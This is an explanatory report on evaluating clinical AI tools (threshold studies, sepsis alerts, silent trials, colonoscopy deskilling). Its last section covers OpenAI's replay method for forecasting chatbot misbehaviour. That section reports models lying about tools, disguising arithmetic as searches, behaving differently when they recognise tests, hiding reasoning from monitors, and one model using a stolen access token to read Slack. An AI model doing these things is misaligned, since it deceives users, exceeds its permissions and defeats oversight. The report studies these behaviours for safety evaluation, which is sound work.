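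Changing the threshold also changes the total number of pages, and a comparison at the cut-off cannot measure the effect of that. Patients scoring 59 and 60 are on the same wards and share the same nurses. If 600 extra pages slow those nurses down, both patients suffer, but the jump in outcomes between them may not change. The jump can even exaggerate the benefit of a page, because when a nurse leaves a patient scoring 59 to answer a page about one scoring 60, any harm to the first patient makes the jump larger.

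A hospital has to use other thresholds to learn about them. Xie and colleagues note that they could have evaluated an alert at a 100% rise in creatinine only if Wales had used that threshold, if regions had set different thresholds, or if the threshold had changed during the study.

### When the model and the threshold keep changing

Hospitals change thresholds and update the models behind the scores, which complicates the method. A score of 57 may have triggered a page in March, when the cut-off was 55, but not in June, after the cut-off rose to 60. If the hospital has also refitted the model, patients who score 57 in June may differ from those who scored 57 in March. And because updates use earlier patients' outcomes, paging for one patient can change later patients' scores.

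Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, deal with this by calculating *counterfactual risks*. These are the scores that a patient would have received under each version of the model, measured from the cut-off that went with it. The method has three steps:

1. Rescore every patient with every version. After a single update, each patient has two scores, one from before the update and one from after it. With many updates, analysts compress the list into a few numbers, since the versions usually resemble each other.
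2. Fit a model that predicts outcomes from these scores, with separate curves for patients who got the intervention and those who didn't.
3. For patients whose score under the current version is close to the current cut-off, average the difference between the two predictions.

Updates can even help, by supplying some of the overlap that a fixed cut-off lacks. Of two patients with the same scores as each other under both versions, one may have come in March and triggered a page, while the other came in June and did not.

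The proof requires average outcomes to change smoothly with the counterfactual risks. Analysts must also be able to calculate those risks from the records, which means keeping every old version of the model. The proof also assumes that patients arriving early and late come from the same population and that the same treatment works equally well throughout. This is harder to accept, because a change in patients or in care is often why a hospital updates its model. If care improved between March and June, the comparison between those two patients would mix the effect of the page with the effect of better care.

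So far the method has been tested only in simulations. In one, a clinic referred patients to a heart disease programme and adjusted its threshold every 100 patients to keep referrals near 30%. After 3,000 patients, the method estimated that a referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, and the true figure was 24.7. The method was less accurate when the model itself changed. When the model was regularly recalibrated, the estimated effect was 0.132 and the true effect was 0.090, although the interval included the true value. Over 2,000 repetitions of each simulation, the method's errors were smaller than those of four simpler methods.

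Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues advise hospitals to wait before the first update and to make only a few small changes. Otherwise the threshold may shift in response to random noise, and a single patient may influence later versions so much that nobody can reconstruct the scores.

### Alerts that reach some sites first

Many changes have no useful cut-off but reach different places at different times. Suppose the paging tool went live in the hospital's east wing while the west wing was still waiting for cables. Bad outcomes fell from 8% to 6% in the east wing and from 9% to 8% in the west. The west wing's fall can't be due to the tool, so analysts subtract it and credit the tool with a fall of one percentage point instead of two. This method, *difference in differences*, assumes that both wings would have changed by the same amount without the tool. That assumption could be wrong if the east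 wing also hired more nurses that month.

Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a London multisite hospital network*, used a phased introduction in which clinicians could see the alert for some patients while it ran silently for others. The same software had therefore flagged the patients in both groups. After the researchers weighted the groups to make them similar, the odds of death were 24% lower with visible alerts. Among patients who needed antibiotics, the odds of getting them within an hour were 71% higher.

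A fall of 24% is large for an on-screen alert. The network didn't introduce the alert in random order, so the groups may have differed in ways that the weighting didn't correct for. Honeyford and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the alert itself helped or whether it prompted wider efforts to improve sepsis care. A hospital that bought the software without making those efforts might see much less benefit.

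In a larger follow-up, *Digital innovation in healthcare*, Honeyford, Timney and colleagues (2025) studied four English health service trusts, three of which introduced a sepsis screening tool between 2016 and 2017. They used an *interrupted time series*, which fits the trend in deaths before a change, extends it forward and compares it with what happened. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after the three tools were introduced, but this result changed once the researchers allowed for existing trends and the mix of patients, which gives reason for caution.

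| Trust | What it introduced | Change in odds of death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Screening tool on paper | −7% | −18% to +5% |
| B | Digital alert | −4% | −12% to +5% |
| C | Digital alert | −17% | −25% to −9% |
| D | Electronic records, with no sepsis tool | +27% | +1% to +61% |

(For trust C, the text of the paper gives 14% instead of the 17% in its table of results.)

The most instructive result is from Trust D, where the measured odds of death rose by 27% with a new electronic records system. The system probably didn't cause more deaths, and the researchers attribute the rise to changes in how staff recorded diagnoses. A change in recording could therefore also produce a fall of 17%. One piece of evidence against this explanation is that the tools had no significant effect on deaths among patients with stomach or gut bleeding, whom a sepsis alert shouldn't help. But that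 check would miss a change that affected only the recording of infections.

*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2026), the group's final report, also draws on interviews with staff, who thought alerts were most useful on general wards and in hospitals with a 24-hour emergency outreach team. This might explain why similar alerts do better in some trusts than in others, though the interviews can't test it.

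### Comparing before with after

If a hospital switches everywhere at once, analysts can only compare the results with those from before the switch. This happened at two emergency departments in San Diego, where a deep learning model called COMPOSER began warning nurses about possible sepsis in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model reduced deaths among sepsis patients by 1.9 percentage points.

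The observed death rate fell by only 0.8 percentage points, from 10.3% to 9.5%. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical forecast that the death rate would have risen to 11.4% without COMPOSER. The forecast allowed for season, patient numbers, age, other illnesses and Covid. Predicting a rise is reasonable, as the five months after the launch included the whole winter, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. Still, more than half of the estimated benefit depends on a predicted rise that did not happen. The fall was statistically significant at only one of the two departments.

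The definition of sepsis may also have contributed to the lower death rate. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a blood culture and several days of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. In the English trusts, recorded sepsis became more common after screening tools were introduced, and a smaller share of the patients recorded as having it died. In San Diego, the study's figures imply 7.2 sepsis patients a day before the launch and 7.9 after it, while deaths among them stayed at about three every four days. Winter infections could explain the extra patients, and patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, so the alert may well have saved lives. But the death rate could also have fallen because the count included more patients who were unlikely to die anyway.

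The hospital had spent six months preparing, with training sessions for nurses and regular feedback, and nurses who had learned more about sepsis might have caught more cases without any software. Boussina and colleagues suggest faster antibiotics as a likely mechanism, because patients got them sooner when the nurse answered an alert with "will notify MD immediately" than with "no infection suspected". That comparison has the same hidden confounding as pages sent by hand, since nurses call a doctor about patients who look infected.

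*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) reports fewer deaths than predicted after one healthcare system began showing clinicians the scores from Epic's Early Detection of Sepsis Model. Researchers trained models on 86,884 hospital encounters from before clinicians could see the scores, then used those models to predict outcomes for 14,254 encounters afterwards. The actual death rate was 1.21%, about a third below the predicted 1.82%. There were also fewer long stays and less antibiotic use than predicted.

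These figures are hard to believe. They cover all inpatients, most of whom don't have sepsis, so the alert would have had to prevent a third of all hospital deaths. The period afterwards ran only from late August to late December 2024, which leaves out the second half of winter. Encounters per day also fell from about 195 to 111. Unless the hospitals lost over 40% of their patients, the two groups probably come from different wards or records selected in different ways. A model trained on the earlier group could then predict too many deaths for the later one, even if the alert did nothing.

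### Letting chance set the order

A hospital that plans to introduce a change in stages can avoid many of these problems by randomising the order. In the SCREEN trial, five hospitals in Saudi Arabia did this with a simple electronic sepsis alert. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the software ran on all 45 wards, but staff could not see its alerts at first. After a two-month baseline, the alerts became visible on five more wards every two months, in random order, until every ward had them. Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days.

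Analysts of such a trial still have to adjust for the date, because visible alerts become more common over time and care may be improving for other reasons. But they can compare wards with and without alerts in the same month, knowing that chance alone decided which wards had them. The paging hospital could also draw lots to decide the order in which wards switch to its new rule. This would add little work if some wards have to wait because the hospital can't switch them all on the same day.

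## Running a new version silently beside the old one

In the SCREEN trial, sepsis software ran on all 45 wards for two months before any nurse could see its alerts. A hospital can also run a new version silently before deciding whether to adopt it, while staff see only the old version's alerts.

At the paging hospital, a silent run would correct a simplification in the log study, which counted only each patient's first score. If the scores of all 2,000 patients who would trigger a page under the new rule later fell below 50 and rose back once, the rule would send 4,000 pages. Analysts could count these from old records if the hospital had stored every score, but only a live run shows whether new software can process data as they arrive.

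### How to run a silent trial

1. Connect the new version to the live inputs. Data on a ward can arrive late, out of order or not at all. Tonekaboni, Morgenshtern and colleagues (2022), in *How to validate Machine Learning Models Prior to Deployment*, planned a silent trial in a 42-bed children's intensive care unit in Toronto. In a speed test, half of the data passed through their system within 5 seconds, but the slowest tenth took more than a minute.
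2. Hide the outputs from everyone who makes decisions about the patients, including any researcher who also works shifts on the ward.
3. Fix the measures, the length of the trial and the stopping rules beforehand. The length depends mainly on how many bad outcomes the trial will include. If 24 patients have one and the new rule flags 19 of them, it has caught 79%, but the 95% interval runs from about 60% to 90%.
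4. Get the true outcomes from people who haven't seen the outputs.
5. Compare results between groups of patients, and read the records of individual failures.
6. Choose a threshold, count the pages it would send in each shift, and check both on new patients.

The fourth step is hard because staff are still treating the patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that some apparent false alarms may involve patients who were getting worse until clinicians stepped in. On the paging ward, the old rule's pages add to the problem. For scores from 40 to 59, analysts can judge the new rule on patients whom the lottery left without a page, since they are a random sample of that group, although nurses will still have helped some of them unprompted.

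In intensive care there may be no recorded outcome to check a model's estimates against, because nobody writes down how close a child came to deteriorating at a given minute. Tonekaboni and colleagues planned to ask medical trainees instead, who would have no responsibility for the patients while taking part. A trainee would scan a code at the bedside and estimate the child's risk before seeing the model's estimate, then correct the model's estimate and explain why. Comparing the trainee's two answers would also show how much the model had influenced the trainee. The published paper is a plan for a six-month trial of up to 1,200 patients, so it has no such results.

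### Kidney scans in Toronto

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed its first live test at the same hospital. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with a swollen kidney and predicts whether the cause is an obstruction that will need surgery. Many of these swellings go away without treatment, but it can take years of scans, and sometimes tests with catheters and radioactive tracers, to find out which ones will.

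The team trained the model on 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children, and it had an AUROC of 0.90 on the fifth of the scans held back for testing. The model then ran silently from August to December 2020. Doctors treated the children as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions, and the researchers later collected the decisions about surgery. On these 523 scans, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had chosen to catch 90% of obstructions, the model labelled every kidney as obstructed.

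The researchers found that the children in the new data were younger than those in the old data, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61, that more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and that the images were PNG files instead of JPEGs. They first gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney, which helped only slightly. Then they saved the new images as JPEGs before giving them to the model.

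| AUROC | Images only | Images, age and side |
|---|---|---|
| Original test scans | 0.90 | – |
| First silent trial, images as received | 0.50 | Slightly higher |
| First silent trial, images saved as JPEGs | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.92 | 0.91 |

The file format therefore explains nearly all of the failure. Comparing the children's ages beforehand would not have revealed this problem, but testing the model on a few dozen images from the clinic's current system probably would have.

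The team needed a second silent trial because it had used the first to find and test its repairs. The final model caught more than 90% of obstructions in every group the researchers checked, whether divided by sex, kidney side, ultrasound machine or postcode. The share of unobstructed kidneys it correctly cleared varied much more, though it was above 50% in every group.

Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of one child as independent, so the samples behind these figures contain less information than their size suggests. They also counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery, but the decision to operate depends partly on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Since the surgeons hadn't seen the predictions, though, the model couldn't have influenced the decisions used to test it.

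### What most silent trials leave out

The Toronto team also timed the software, which gave an answer in under a minute, and surveyed 44 families. Of these, 68% supported using AI in their child's care. Those who didn't were worried that it would replace contact with the doctor or felt they knew too little about it. The team used the survey responses in designing the program's screens.

Few silent trials go this far. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, published in *Nature Health*, covers studies published from 2015 to 2025. It found 891 articles, of which 75 met its criteria. Nearly all of these reported measures of accuracy such as the AUROC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site established about the patients, and those checks varied in thoroughness. The review also found relatively little information about the people who would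 use the tools. Such trials still have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI), an international group, is writing guidance for silent trials. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) want these trials to cover more than accuracy, including data security, the choice of thresholds, fairness between local groups of patients, and how a tool fits into the working day. McCradden, who leads the project and was also on the Toronto team, would like silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt an AI tool.

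Such a rule would catch mistakes like the one with the image files, but it wouldn't show whether patients do better. Evidence of that is much scarcer. HealthDay (2026) reports a University of Toronto study which found that researchers had evaluated the clinical effectiveness of only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States.

### Consent, and the patient in danger

Silent trials usually run without each patient's consent. The Toronto hospital's ethics board waived consent for the intensive care trial because care would not change and the unit lacked the staff to ask everyone. In the United States, silent studies typically qualify for a faster ethics review, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*. The board must still decide whether the software counts as a medical device and require checks for bias between groups.

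Ethics boards have accepted similar arguments for alerts that staff can see. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* describes a trial of live cardiac arrest warnings for which four South Korean hospitals waived consent. The researchers argued that the risk was minimal because doctors could ignore the warnings, and that asking for consent might make the group of patients unrepresentative. The claim of minimal risk is stronger for a silent trial, where the main danger is to privacy.

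Two papers disagree about whether patients must be told. *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* (2025) argues that doctors have no duty to disclose that software helped with a decision, and that requiring disclosure could even harm patients. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* argues that health systems must tell both patients and staff about suicide prediction models, including that they can be wrong. Both papers concern tools in use. For a silent trial, a public notice would take little effort, and the doubts of a third of the Toronto families are a reason to provide one.

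The hardest case is a hidden warning about someone who may be about to die. *Protecting Life While Preserving Liberty* suggests that if an AI model can predict suicide reliably, its prediction may count as a foreseeable risk, which calls for action such as a safety check. Kwong and colleagues instead emphasise that acting on an untested prediction could harm the patient. Acting on the kidney model's first predictions, for example, would have meant treating every child as needing surgery. The two positions are compatible, because a silent trial is meant to find out whether the predictions are reliable.

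The argument for hiding the model's warnings weakens as evidence builds that they are right, so a stopping rule can end the silent phase once the model reaches an agreed standard. The hospital should also decide beforehand that researchers will report any plain fact they notice staff have missed, such as a dangerous potassium result from an hour ago, whatever the model predicts. Anyone reading the record should do the same. Each report changes a patient's care, so the analysts need to record it and allow for it in the results.

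### When people start to react

A silent trial can count the extra pages but can't show how nurses would respond to them, because nurses never receive them. Suppose nurses now answer 90% of the old rule's 1,400 pages promptly, reaching 1,260 patients. If the new rule sent 2,000 pages and nurses answered 60% of them promptly, they would reach only 1,200. The new rule would get prompt help to more patients only if nurses answered more than 63% of its pages promptly.

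Staff might also trust the tool too much. A nurse who is used to being paged may take silence as a sign that a patient is fine. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that people may agree with software because overruling it and being wrong is harder to defend. Others will find ways around the tool, such as recording a slightly faster breathing rate to trigger a page. Chatbot users also react to what it says, so a silent run can test only the new version's next reply.

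A tool that finds what it should may still not change results. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a review of 44 randomised trials of software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7% of patients with the software and 36.7% without it. But when Zhou's unit at Stanford tried such a system for three months, the rates were 40.1% with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it.

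### Do doctors lose skill?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who had been using this software worked without it. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, leaving out the first 100 at each centre after its arrival. Each of the 19 doctors had done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

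| | Colonoscopies | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who rely on the software may become less attentive without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they had such software, and another in which doctors reading mammograms missed more when they expected help from software.

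If that explanation is right, comparing days with and without AI is a misleading way to measure the effect of adoption. Detection is 2.9 points higher with the software than without it (25.3% against 22.4%), but 3.1 points lower than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same effect could have inflated the benefits measured in earlier randomised trials. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had already been using AI.

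A change in patients or workload could also explain the Polish result. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen both with and without the software, and both later rates are below the earlier 28.4%. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the heavier workload could also have tired or hurried the doctors, and that three months is a short time to lose a skill built over 27 years.

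The researchers adjusted for sex and age, but they split age only into under 60 and over. The later patients were about three years younger, and detection rises with age. More of them were also men, which should have raised detection. The reasons for referral differed significantly between the two periods and were unknown for 37% of patients, though Budzyń and colleagues call them broadly similar. Zhou notes that the study also lacks withdrawal times, which are how long the doctor spent looking while taking the instrument out.

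All four centres introduced the software within three weeks of each other, so there is no centre without it to compare against when measuring the effect of the suspension alone. The fall in detection probably wasn't due to chance, but the study can't separate the effect of lost skill from the effects of different patients and busier days. Yuichi Mori, one of its authors, told Scientific American that the effect needs more study and that there is no established remedy.

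A longer Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no such decline. It followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, with the software in half of the examination rooms, and compared 2,356 matched patients from each kind of room. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived kept their higher rate without it, and the others showed no significant change.

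This study has weaknesses too. The researchers excluded about 70% of the centre's patients, and they found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without the software but only 16 in the rooms with it. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), they argue that the software is unlikely to have caused this difference, because the cancers averaged two centimetres across and doctors would rarely need help to see them. They attribute it to unmeasured differences between the patients, but such differences could also have hidden a small loss of skill.

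The paging hospital could use its lottery to watch for the same problem. If patients with scores from 40 to 59 who get no page do worse from month to month, nurses may be noticing less on their own. That decline would also raise the measured benefit of a page, so the analysts should track outcomes in each group as well as the difference between them.

### When every ward switches

A tool that works well on one ward can fail when the whole hospital adopts it, because wards share staff. Suppose one emergency nurse answers all pages and spends 20 minutes on each, so that the nurse can answer μ = 3 an hour. In busy hours, the old rule sends λ = 1.4 pages an hour. If pages come at random and the time each takes varies in the way the simplest queueing model assumes, the average wait in hours is

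W = λ / [μ(μ − λ)].

Under the old rule, this gives a wait of 17.5 minutes. If one ward in ten adopts the new rule, pages rise to 1.46 an hour and the wait to 19 minutes, which nobody would notice. If all ten adopt it, pages rise to 2.0 an hour and the wait to 40 minutes. A pilot on one ward would therefore miss most of the delay. So would a silent trial, because it adds no work for the nurse.

Wide adoption can also change who is in the queue. If earlier pages lead to earlier treatment, fewer patients will reach high scores, and the threshold chosen in the silent trial will no longer produce the same number of pages. In colonoscopy, patients with adenomas often come back for follow-up examinations, so software that finds more adenomas lengthens the queue for everyone else. A change in the queue can quickly change the data. Within weeks of a decision about screening, the Polish centres were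 examining many more patients, with a different mix of ages and sexes.

### Simulating the ward

A hospital can explore some of these effects by building a computer model of the ward, in which simulated patients arrive, get worse, trigger pages and wait for a nurse. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) reviews simulations of this kind. It identified at least 886 studies of decision-support tools from the past three decades, fewer than 3% of which used such a simulation. Some of the simulation studies compared outcomes with and without a tool, some also varied the assumptions, and some used the results to adjust the tool itself. They often measured effects on patients, delays and costs, but not on staff well-being.

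A silent trial can supply some of what such a model needs, such as how many pages would go out and when. Existing records can show how long nurses spend at the bedside. But the share of pages that nurses would answer is an assumption, and it can determine the result. If nurses ignored 30% of the new rule's pages, the load on the emergency nurse would fall back to 1.4 an hour and the average wait to 17.5 minutes. Waiting times would look excellent, although 600 of every 2,000 patients with a page would get no visit.

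The hospital should therefore run the simulation with a wide range of response rates and find the rate below which the new rule is no longer an improvement. If that threshold is 20% or lower, the exact response rate hardly matters. If it is 63%, the hospital needs to measure the response rate, for example by showing the new pages to staff on a few wards first, as the London hospitals did with their sepsis alert. Even that measurement may be too high, since nurses who get a few extra pages may answer a larger share of them than nurses who get hundreds.

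## Replaying recorded traffic through a new model

Replaying the new paging rule on stored records is reliable for each patient's first score but less so for later scores, which an earlier page might have changed. The problem is worse for chatbots, because their replies shape most of what users type next.

OpenAI deals with this by replaying one reply at a time. It published the method in June 2026 under the name Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

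1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the present model. Keep each conversation up to that message and drop everything after it, including the old reply.
2. Have the candidate model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and count. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast of how often the new model will show it.
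5. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare.

Another AI model grades both the replayed and the real conversations, so a close match between the two sets of results shows that the replay resembled real use, but not that the grades were correct. If the grader missed half of all lies, it would miss them both before and after release, and the forecast would still look accurate.

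### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in their 1.3 million conversations, which came from four versions of GPT-5. Their main test was on GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. They compared replay with two simpler forecasting methods. The first uses OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The second assumes that each kind of misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the previous model.

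The difficult prompts cover only nine kinds of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment. Over three launches, the rate of one of these kinds rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did in 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model had given an unsafe answer to any extremism prompt, so those prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, replay's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10. Nine of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the team analysed after the fact.

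Replay can also forecast how often a fault will occur. OpenAI reported a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. Forecasts for GPT-5.4 ranged from much better than this to much worse.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
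| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Stating things its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser tool to do arithmetic but presents it as a search. Replay underestimated how often this happened by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been off by a factor of about three.

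Replay did no better than assuming unchanged rates across all 20 faults. In the team's overall score, its large error on untrue statements cancelled out its success on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit. Replay gave the closer forecast for 8 of the 11 faults that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasize the 8 out of 11 because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on faults selected for large changes, and nobody knows before release which faults those will be.

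The team filed its forecasts in a public registry on 6 March, before the release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. It then made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The new forecasts beat the forecasts from difficult prompts on 8 of 9 faults (p = 0.006). The team later found a mistake in how it had calculated the prompts' forecasts, and correcting it reduced the lead to 6 of 9 (p = 0.047). The team says the corrected result should not count as confirmation, because it had already seen the outcomes.

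### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, or because people bring different conversations to the new model. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 a second time, on its own conversations from after the release. Let F be the forecast based on GPT-5.2's conversations, S the rate when GPT-5.4 replays its own conversations, and R the real rate. Then

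F/R = (S/R) × (F/S).

S and R come from the same set of conversations, so any difference between them beyond chance is due to the replay environment. F and S come from the same environment, so a difference between them is due to the conversations. The two errors multiply and can partly cancel each other out.

The environment caused the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking.

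Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the replies with different software from the software that served users, and say they have since fixed this. Tools are a harder problem, because a web search may return different results a month later. Calculator hacking was probably especially sensitive to such differences because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

The conversations had a small effect in this launch partly because GPT-5.4 followed a similar model and the team measured its faults in the second and third weeks after release, before users had much time to find new uses for it. For the typical fault, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those months, so users didn't cause all of this variation, but it is still a reason to replay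 the most recent conversations available.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its July release, reports a later check on the environment. Replaying GPT-5.5's conversations through the same model gave a median error of a factor of 1.2, and most errors were no larger than chance would produce. The check covered only disallowed content and left out faults involving tools, where the worst error had been.

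For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that release, OpenAI replayed the same GPT-5.5 conversations through both the old model and the new one, so any error that affected both replays equally would cancel out. The comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 with no correction for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. The company had also altered its replay software so much that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, so outsiders can't tell whether its forecasts are improving.

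### Why replay looks less like a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in real use. To measure how often this could happen with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of the model whether a conversation was real or a test. They also had monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested, graded or watched.

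| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |
| Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–27% |

Ordinary tests are recognizable mostly by their format. In their reasoning, the copies mentioned exam-style questions, for example, or requests for a file called solution.py. A replayed conversation has no such cues unless a real user included them, as some did. GPT-5.2 mistook 5% of real conversations for tests, and most of those came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

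This advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that, in replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate in the original traffic was 0.76%, but the comparison isn't exact because several models had produced that traffic. Reasoning about grading or oversight, a broader measure, occurred at almost the same rate in replayed and real traffic.

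Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker guide. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and reveals less incriminating information in it. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the next version, relays OpenAI's finding that this version shows still more signs of test awareness. Mowshowitz expects future models always to recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. The replay figures don't show Astra always recognising tests, since over 90% of its cases had no visible sign of recognition, but they can't rule out recognition that the model left unwritten.

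### Coding agents and simulated tools

A coding agent may read files, run commands, send network requests and change a database before it first replies to the user. The result of each action depends on the state of other systems at that moment. Rebuilding all those systems for a test is often impractical, but running an untested model on the live ones could cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

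Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model write the tools' responses, and gave it four aids:

- The original session. If the candidate issues the same command as the old model did, it gets the same result, including any failure of a service.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a sealed-off environment where the second model can run commands.
- A searchable collection of past commands and responses from other sessions.
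- Read-only access to network services, so that it can look things up but not change them.

The test used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, recorded with GPT-5.4 and replayed with GPT-5.5. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the four aids, it picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

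The judge was based on GPT-5.4, and a better judge might find differences that it missed. Convincing sessions also don't guarantee a realistic rate of faults. The evidence on that point is a replay of GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, in which the rates of misbehaviour were roughly within the margin of error of the real ones.

OpenAI used this method before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks through both Astra and Sol and had a monitor rate the misbehaviour in each session from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one such case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and Astra took a secret access token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Astra had 34 sessions at level 3 and Sol had 73, a difference too large to be due to chance. Neither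 had any at level 4. Searching for passwords and other credentials was one of the few faults that were more common in Astra than in Sol.

The judge mistook Astra's replayed session for the real one 42.6% of the time, so the simulation was less convincing than in the earlier study. A more serious problem is that the monitor judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, the monitor could have missed some faults, which would account for part of the fall from 73 to 34. To check whether test awareness explained the difference, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. Astra still had 57% fewer level 3 sessions, but this check relies on the same written reasoning.

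### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the companies that run chatbots have recent private conversations to replay. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests a public substitute, WildChat. It holds a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share what they typed. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five newer OpenAI models write a new last reply to each, and compared the rates of 19 faults in the new replies with those in OpenAI's own traffic.

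Old conversations gave less accurate predictions than recent ones but were still useful. In the main paper, which covers three of the models, Williams and colleagues report an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Replaying WildChat also 64% of the time correctly predicted which of two models would do better, compared with 50% for guessing. It produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, even though the models in the original conversations didn't do this.

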